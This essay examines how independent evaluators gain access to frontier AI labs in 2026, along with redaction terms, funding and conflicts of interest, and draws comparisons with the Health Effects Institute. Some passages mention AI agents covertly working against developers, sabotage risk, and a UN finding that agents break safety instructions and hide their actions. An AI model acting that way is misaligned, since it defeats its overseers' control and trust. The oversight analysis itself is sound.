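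In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier lab give evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trained its models and the finished models themselves. Amodei said Anthropic would do this even if no other company did. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. This promise is looser, since a company could keep it by hiring someone to test a finished model.

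The pledges left open what "employee-like" meant. On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets out five conditions:

1. Evaluators should have full control over what they write. A frontier lab should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings.

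2. Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.

3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and to speak directly to the company's board. The company may remove material only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

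4. The company should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, by suing them or by cutting off their funding.

5. Evaluators should see what the company's own senior risk staff see, and talk to employees candidly and in private.

Several signatories lead organisations that do this kind of work, so they stand to gain from wide access. Even so, the conditions address failures in earlier cases. Nancy Olivieri's contract with Apotex would not have met the third condition. FDA reviewers had no way to see a Merck trial in progress, whereas the fifth condition would give evaluators comparable access to an AI model.

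OpenAI published its own expectations four days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company listed four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. One principle was that a company should have time to fix a problem before the assessors publish it. Security researchers commonly accept such a delay, because a description of an unrepaired fault can help an attacker. The delay is harder to justify when assessors find that a company has broken one of its own commitments, because publishing that finding endangers only the company's reputation.

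### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic was the first to begin. In *An update on independent evaluators*, dated 15 October 2026, it announced that it had started giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture is also Anthropic's business partner, which the Forum's first condition seems to rule out.

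EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access to internal tools similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Under the reported terms, METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions. Anthropic can, however, remove information in categories agreed in advance, and it decides which passages fall into them.

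Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. It therefore wants evaluators to see the information and report their reasoning to the public. It also says evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. METR meets this standard in one respect, since it takes no payment for its risk assessments. However, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that companies let it use their models for free.

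Gyges argues that none of this makes METR a meaningful check, because METR has too few people, some of its staff are friends with employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, and Gyges objects that those supervisors have a regulator's authority behind them. The objection is correct, and it applies equally to the comparison with resident inspectors at nuclear plants, whom the owners have to admit. But Gyges underestimates how awkward it would be for Anthropic to expel an evaluator it had publicly invited, especially just after an unfavourable report.

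### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its programme a month later, on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The announcement names four organisations, each with its own subject and terms: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Goodfire develops interpretability tools, and Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that investigates how AI models behave.

| Evaluators | Staff or duration | Subject | Main restriction |
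|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Anthropic's risks and how it assesses them | Anthropic decides what fits the redaction categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Employees' remarks need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally | Misbehaviour in one large training run, then monitoring | The first assessment covers only that run |
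| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team of interpretability researchers | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | No published results on internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of the agreements. Its staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also review selected internal tests and many records of earlier ones. They must ask OpenAI for anything else, and OpenAI can refuse. But Transluce will publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's refusals, and explain how each refusal affected its conclusions. Academics in the Meta project had no comparable public list of what they could not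 see.

Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, which pays only for computing, equipment and office space. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are a sensible precaution against spies or people with shares in a rival, but they also let OpenAI turn away a reviewer it expects to be difficult. OpenAI's general rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods apply to all four organisations.

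Disputes between Transluce and OpenAI over access or redactions go to OpenAI's executives and can then go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly and will give it the complete report. This satisfies the Forum's demand for contact with the board. But the committee members are part of OpenAI, so no outsider settles these disputes.

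The rule on internal-only models is the most serious limit on Transluce's right to publish. If its staff found that an unreleased model deceives people and a released one does not, they could tell the committee about both models but the public only about the released one. The public would then get a reassuring report from evaluators who were alarmed. Apollo Research had argued that external evaluators need to be inside a company largely because of the risks from models that the company uses internally before release. OpenAI has an obvious reason to keep such models secret, since competitors could learn from their capabilities how far ahead it was. Transluce could delay its results until the model was released, if the agreement allowed that, but some internal models are never released.

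### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's terms

Transluce says its own access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, makes the same complaint about the whole programme. He welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners and its decision to act voluntarily, and he thinks the pilots may well satisfy the White House Accord. But OpenAI cited the Accord in its announcement without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September, and Mowshowitz takes this as a sign of retreat.

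The most specific criticism is about conversations with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging platform. Apollo Research can talk freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantial.

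Apollo Research also cannot publish what an OpenAI employee has said unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. This rule is defensible because casual remarks may be wrong or out of date, and publishing them could mislead people. But informal knowledge has been important in the past. An Oak Ridge engineer, for example, reported that his colleagues had doubts about emergency cooling. Under terms like Apollo's, the AEC could have refused to confirm those doubts, and the public would have learned only of the refusal.

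Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions it works under, which it calls "meta-transparency", as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo's two reports will identify the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but cannot request cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. In practice these grounds can be hard to separate, because the most damaging evidence will often be confidential.

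OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for judging its main safety claims. OpenAI's point about standards is weak, because the Forum had published its minimum conditions two months earlier and Anthropic had already given METR wider access. Still, a pilot is a reasonable way to begin, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

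Employees also have reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators, because OpenAI dismissed researchers for allegedly sharing information with METR. A company needs to be able to discipline staff who pass on trade secrets, and no company would admit evaluators if it could not control what other information left the company. But if the researchers were trying to warn METR about a danger, their dismissal would make others afraid to speak even to evaluators OpenAI had invited. The allegation alone does not show which happened. The Forum's conditions protect evaluators from retaliation but do not mention employees. California's whistleblower protection applies only to employees who go to the authorities or to certain people within the company, so it would probably not cover a warning to METR.

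### What METR's reviews of Anthropic changed

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's work for a year before its staff began working inside the company. Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR examines the argument. For the first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR and answered its questions. The reviewers had to assume that many of the answers were given in good faith, and they warned that a company determined to manipulate the process could have done so.

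The next reviews led Anthropic to revise its reports. In March 2026, METR published reviews of two successive versions of a report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, with an appendix on how the reviews differed (METR, 2026). Readers of an ordinary scientific paper see only the final version, so they cannot tell what the referees objected to. METR had the unredacted text and judged the redactions separately, including how much they covered and whether it agreed with Anthropic's reasons for them.

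In May, METR (2026) was much more critical of a February report on whether Anthropic's models could automate research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample too small and the questions too crude to show much, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also objected that the report considered only full automation, although a model could dangerously speed up research well before it could automate all of it. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed that the risk was very low because its own tests and the model's record since release supported this.

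METR published its original review together with a second one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on non-public evidence, some of which METR had received during other projects with the company. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have left this evidence out of the report. The reviews improved Anthropic's argument and corrected an error, but did not change the conclusion. They came about three months after the model's release, too late to affect the release decision.

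The latest review found a more important discrepancy. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public version of Anthropic's August report with the private one that METR read. Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from one of the company's indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast. The public statement was accurate by that measure, but a reader could easily have imagined a much lower figure.

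METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Without access to the private report, METR could have criticised the public one as vague but could not have shown how close the estimate was to two.

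On the same day, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the staff involved thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on clearly specified tasks. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

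That is partly a safety argument, because Amodei wants the whole industry to slow down, and describing how Anthropic speeds up its research might help others speed up theirs. A company would also say this to protect a commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed. Because METR had the right to disclose the redactions, readers at least know they are taking most of the case on trust. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

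The same right lets readers compare studies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot that involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, could state that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it noted. Readers can therefore put more confidence in its published evidence than in that of the later report. If evaluators could not mention redactions, the two reports would look equally complete.

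### Government testers

Government testers do not depend on the companies for their salaries, and some can read classified intelligence about the people who might misuse a model. Companies have let the best known of these testers, the UK's AI Security Institute (founded in 2023), test models before release and, in some cases, study the design of their safeguards. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic also agreed to give its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release.

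All of these arrangements are voluntary. Like METR, the British institute has no statutory power to demand a model or a company's records, although a company might be more reluctant to offend a government. The institute can publish its methods and results, but it too has to protect confidential information if it wants companies to keep cooperating.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. It lets the European Commission's AI Office require developers of general-purpose models to hand over documents. If these are not enough, the office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model through its programming interface or to its source code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

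These powers are much closer to the nuclear regulator's than anything METR or the British institute has. But they apply mainly to models that a company has put on the European market, and may not cover models used only inside the company. A regulator that could publish its findings may therefore have no right to examine such a model. Transluce can examine one at OpenAI but cannot publish the results.

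Access is also not enough if testers lack the skill to use it. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said in October that evaluators need expertise suited to the system, and that their results are hard to compare because they use different methods. She added that repeating a test may require the model's weights. METR has some of the expertise that governments need, and governments could give evaluators a legal right of entry that no company could revoke. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments might support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

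## Who pays the outside researchers: the Health Effects Institute and AI safety funding

METR takes no fee from Anthropic for its risk assessments, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI, so someone else has to pay their staff. Philanthropists and governments fund much of the AI safety work done outside the companies, and the companies also fund research they do not run. Vehicle makers have similarly funded outside research since 1980 through the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a non-profit in Boston that studies air pollution. Its record is useful evidence on whether an industry can fund honest research into its own product.

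### How HEI keeps its sponsors away from the results

In 1977 Congress required vehicle makers to test the health effects of their exhaust. Greenbaum (2022), then president of the Health Effects Institute (HEI), recalls in the talk *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* that the companies and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) distrusted each other and that each side produced science to defend its own position. The agency's head and the companies' chief executives then agreed to pay for research jointly. The EPA and the vehicle industry each provide half of HEI's core budget. The agency's share for 2015 to 2020 was $25 million, according to its *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019).

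The sponsors have some influence over HEI, because the EPA and the main companies must agree on the members of its board. But the board appoints two scientific committees without consulting either side. The Research Committee selects studies by open competition. A separate Review Committee examines the results, so the people who chose a study do not judge its quality.

HEI publishes all results, favourable or not, with the Review Committee's commentary. Researchers may also publish in journals, but they must give HEI a full report of every analysis they performed, which makes selective reporting much harder. HEI takes no position on policy, because its board feared that people would read later findings as attempts to support an earlier position.

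The Council for Tobacco Research also had a board of distinguished scientists, but cigarette companies were its only sponsors, and their lawyers could fund special projects without the board's approval. HEI's sponsors are vehicle makers, who would generally benefit from evidence that exhaust is harmless, and the EPA, which needs evidence of harm to justify strict rules. A study biased towards either sponsor would give the other a reason to complain.

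### The Six Cities reanalysis

The hardest test of this arrangement came in 1997, when the EPA used two studies to support new limits on fine particles, which come largely from burning fuel. The Harvard Six Cities study had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found death rates 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. An American Cancer Society study of 552,138 adults found a 17% difference.

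Critics thought the researchers had not adjusted enough for smoking and inactivity, and had measured pollution over too few years. Industry representatives and members of Congress wanted the original data. Harvard and the society had promised the participants confidentiality, so they asked HEI to organise an independent check instead.

The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) explains how the institute chose the project's overseers and researchers. The institute kept anyone affiliated with the two studies off the expert panel that oversaw the work, and considered how close and recent other connections were. Thirteen teams applied to do the reanalysis. The panel checked them for conflicts such as a shared university, close collaboration with the original researchers, or work designed to support one side of the dispute.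 It chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

Krewski's team had full access to the data under an agreement signed in March 1998, but had to keep it on secure computers and return or destroy its copies afterwards. The industry's own scientists never received the data and had to trust a team they had not chosen, though industry experts sat on an advisory board that commented on the plan.

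The team audited a sample of the original records and found a few errors that made little difference. When it repeated the calculations, it found an increase in deaths of 28% for the Six Cities study and 18% for the other, both slightly higher than the published figures. The two studies covered different ranges of pollution, and for the same increase of 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre, the figures are about 14% and 7%. The reanalysis confirmed each original team's arithmetic but left a twofold difference in the size of the effect.

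The team then tried other methods. Adding information on exercise and marital status changed little. But in the six cities, allowing for the fall in pollution during the study made the link between particles and deaths much weaker, though still statistically significant. In the larger study, the link weakened when the team took sulphur dioxide into account. It also weakened when the team allowed for similarities between neighbouring cities, which tend to have similar pollution and death rates and so provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated cities.

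The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) praises the reanalysis for confirming the original findings but omits these qualifications. Still, vehicle makers had provided half of HEI's budget, and HEI published a result that supported rules those companies would have to obey.

It did not end the argument, and in 2013 the House science committee subpoenaed the EPA for the data from the same two studies. People who want to analyze the data themselves may not accept a trusted intermediary's analysis, however carefully the intermediary was chosen.

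### The limits of the model

HEI was slow at first. GAO's *Air Quality Standards*, a 1986 review by Congress's auditors, found that HEI had 49 projects under way at an estimated cost of $15 million but had completed only four. The reanalysis took more than three years from Harvard's request to publication. That was fast enough for the EPA's next review of its limits, but an AI company can replace a model several times in that time.

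The sponsors have also been closer to the work than the description of two independent committees suggests. When HEI produced a book on research needs, its authors presented their outlines at a meeting the sponsors attended, and three of the 47 outside peer reviewers worked for General Motors or Ford (Watson, 1988, *Project History and Organization*). HEI listed the reviewers' names and employers, so readers could at least see the connection.

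A greater concern is that sponsors help choose the questions. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Strategic Plan 2025–2030* (2025) says HEI consulted its government and industry sponsors, among others, about what to study over the next five years. A company that cannot change a study's result could still encourage HEI to study something less awkward for the company. Consulting other groups makes this harder, but HEI needs its sponsors to renew their funding.

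HEI has extended the model to oil and gas. HEI Energy's *Sponsors* lists ExxonMobil, ConocoPhillips and Halliburton alongside the EPA and a foundation. The companies gain some respectability from the association, as BP did at Princeton, even if they never influence a study.

### Who funds AI safety work outside the companies

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is a sponsor of HEI's global work and an even more important funder in AI safety. It appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the 2,328 safety papers in the July 2026 conference count. The Long-Term Future Fund, the next most often acknowledged philanthropic funder, appears in ten. In 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single call for proposals.

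These 120 papers are 5% of the total, and about three quarters of all the papers have no visible connection to any safety organisation or specialist funder. Coefficient Giving is dominant among safety philanthropists but pays for a small part of what the conferences publish. Its share is probably larger among groups that evaluate models or work on AI control, which publish less at conferences.

Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021 and has reportedly since moved the shares into a non-profit vehicle.

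Governments have more authority than a charity, but their policies can change quickly. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) points out that the US government dismantled and repurposed its AI Safety Institute in less than two years. It also argues that universities are vulnerable to internal politics and that bodies with industry funding drift towards consensus. HEI is a partial counterexample to the claim about industry funding, but only because half of its money comes from elsewhere. *AI Governance* proposes a new institution, which would not need access to any company's models, to study companies' incentives and whether their safety frameworks change what they do.

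Company money reaches outside researchers in several ways, including the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, announced the fund in 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that the Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, ran it at first. The Forum later took over management, so the fund is now less separate from its sponsors than it was at the start.

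The UK's Alignment Project comes closer to HEI. The AI Security Institute started it in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. By February 2026 the total was £27 million, including £5.6 million promised by OpenAI. The institute runs the grant competition, so researchers do not have to please OpenAI to win a grant. But the institute depends on the same companies for permission to test their models, whereas the EPA could regulate vehicle makers whether or not they helped fund HEI.

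Companies also support work on children's safety. KRDO describes the new Youth AI Safety Institute as "industry-backed" and independent. Its founder, the non-profit Common Sense Media, compares its planned tests to crash-test ratings for cars. Insurers, who lose money when cars are dangerous, pay for one of the best-known US crash-test programs. AI companies have no such clear financial interest in a bad score for their own products.

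The proposal in Tech Policy Press would put a non-profit fund between the companies and their assessors, so that no company paid its own assessor directly. Assessors would then not have to fear losing a particular client. Industry and civil society would both advise the fund, which would define who qualified as independent. Unlike HEI, the fund would not necessarily have a sponsor that wanted the companies' claims to fail.

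### Citations to company-funded papers

Company funding also affects what researchers read. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) used acknowledgements to sort 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences by funder. The data cover AI research in general and end in 2022.

| Funding | Papers | Median citations | "Highly cited" | Citations needed to count |
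|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 12% | 570 |
| Public or charitable | 25,190 | 44 | 4% | 893 |
| None acknowledged | 19,820 | 10 | 2% | 380 |

The 12% figure exaggerates the companies' lead. It appears to rest on the h-index, the largest number *h* for which *h* papers in a group have at least *h* citations each. A larger group usually has a higher h-index, so the publicly funded papers, which were the larger group, needed more citations to count as highly cited. Medians give a fairer comparison. The median company-funded paper received about twice as many citations as the median publicly funded one.

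Gnewuch and Ruas also report a correlation of 0.133 between funding and citations and say that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation. The correct figure is the square of the correlation, about 1.8%. Despite the paper's title, company-funded papers were less insular than publicly funded and unfunded papers, which more strongly favoured citing their own kind.

Companies may fund researchers who were already successful, or pay for tools that are widely cited. The study did not examine the papers' conclusions, so it provides no evidence of a funding effect.

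### Bak-Coleman's case against the evaluators

On 28 November 2026 Joe Bak-Coleman, who had led the earlier study of industry influence on technology research, published *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, which argues that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum are not independent. Independence was the first of the minimum conditions for embedded evaluators that the Forum, a group of 12 organisations, had published in September.

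He starts from a premise the Forum shares, that outside evaluators are useful because they are independent. He then describes where their funding comes from. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that fund the evaluators. Many of these charities are connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and worries about AI catastrophes. Staff also move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. Page Hedley, who runs the Forum member Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and worked for Longview Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder.

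The test in METR's conflict policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a staff member's conflict would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman applies this test to the whole network. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity funded by their investors paid a group called "Cleaner Futures" to inspect them. He concludes that the public has little reason to see the evaluators as independent.

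The connections are real, though he calls his map of them incomplete and used AI extensively to make it. Some are less troubling than others. One of his examples, a METR board member who was a founding adviser to Transluce, connects two evaluators but no company. The comparison with oil is also weaker than it looks, because an oil investor would probably want an inspector to find nothing wrong, while many effective altruist donors fund evaluators because they expect AI to be dangerous. If these donors influence the evaluators' work, they may well make it more alarming.

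That leaves a different problem, closer to industrial selection. Donors who worry most about AI escaping human control will fund people who study that, and those people will train the next evaluators. Misinformation or harm to workers could get less attention even if every published finding were correct. A donor with shares in one company might also want a harsh report on its rivals. METR's critical reviews of Anthropic show that these ties do not stop it from criticising a company, but they do not show whether the ties affect which questions it studies.

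### METR's policy and the small field

METR told Curi that it takes no funding from frontier labs. This removes the simplest conflict of interest, which Robert Kehoe had when the lead industry paid for his laboratory. It does not address Bak-Coleman's complaint about donors and staff.

On staffing, AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that people from the labs are well suited to judging models. Someone who has worked at a company knows where it keeps its records and which of its claims to doubt. Miles Brundage, for example, left OpenAI and in January 2026 launched AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). An Anthropic employee recently moved to METR.

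The small-field argument is partly out of date, because most conference papers on safety now come from researchers outside the established organisations. Probably few of these researchers have seen a frontier model in training, so former company staff are still hard to replace for work that requires that experience. But evaluators could find statisticians and interpretability researchers elsewhere, as HEI did when it found researchers in Canada.

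Some ties can also be avoided for a particular assessment. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR's spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That is a good answer to concerns about the investigation, provided nobody had discussed the appointment earlier, but METR has since agreed to assess OpenAI from the inside. METR could avoid the problem by keeping that investigator off the OpenAI work.

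### Loopholes in the Forum's conflict rules

People involved with the Forum pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, the Forum's 19-page rules on independence, and he went through them on 3 December (*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, 2026). The rules include a question about whether anyone working on an evaluation "simultaneously" works for the company or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the company last week, or is about to join it, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

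He gives three examples:

- One evaluator on the assessment of Anthropic that METR published on 5 November was talking to Anthropic about a job, but METR's checklist recorded no simultaneous employment.

- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI and contributed to the system card for GPT-4o, then co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model.

- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on a report that covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist did not mention his old job.

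The first case is the most serious, because a job offer gives someone a reason to please the company now. METR did disclose the talks elsewhere in the assessment, so it did more than the checklist required. Cunningham's case is less straightforward because he had criticised OpenAI when he left, so readers might suspect him of being too harsh as easily as too lenient. Either way, they needed to know about his job.

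The rules also bar the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but they don't bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now working inside OpenAI. The rules would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not forbid the arrangement. Bak-Coleman found no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for their medical guidelines. Someone with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but may not vote on the relevant recommendations.

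He also objects that the rules don't cover some family ties, allow donors' stakes in AI companies to go undisclosed, and cannot stop evaluators from softening a report so that the company will invite them back. The last problem is hard to solve while access is voluntary, but adding a few questions to a form would fix the others. AEF-1 does have a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, which a careful evaluator could read as covering most of his examples, but it lets the person with the conflict decide whether it is relevant.

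### The dispute over the UN's AI panel

Similar objections came up at the United Nations, where the General Assembly set up the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that countries argued much more over the panel's independence from governments than over its independence from technology companies. Developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel and more say in nominating experts, and richer countries firmly opposed this.

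In July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026) that the panel had still not explained how it would secure or demonstrate its independence. On 21 September, the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The panel found that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

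Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it was assessing, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists Yoshua Bengio as co-chair of the panel and co-president of LawZero, a safety non-profit. LawZero's funding illustrates how such ties arise, since its early donors included Open Philanthropy, which gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round.

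The brief said that basic security practices had been overlooked and criticised how companies train their agents, so it hardly favoured OpenAI. If donors influenced it, they are more likely to have encouraged its emphasis on loss of control, a danger that Bengio had warned about before LawZero existed. A shared donor is therefore weak evidence that the findings are wrong. But governments that already distrusted the panel now have an easy reason to ignore it. For a brief about one company, the panel could have followed HEI's example and given the final review to members with no connection to that company, its rivals or their funders.
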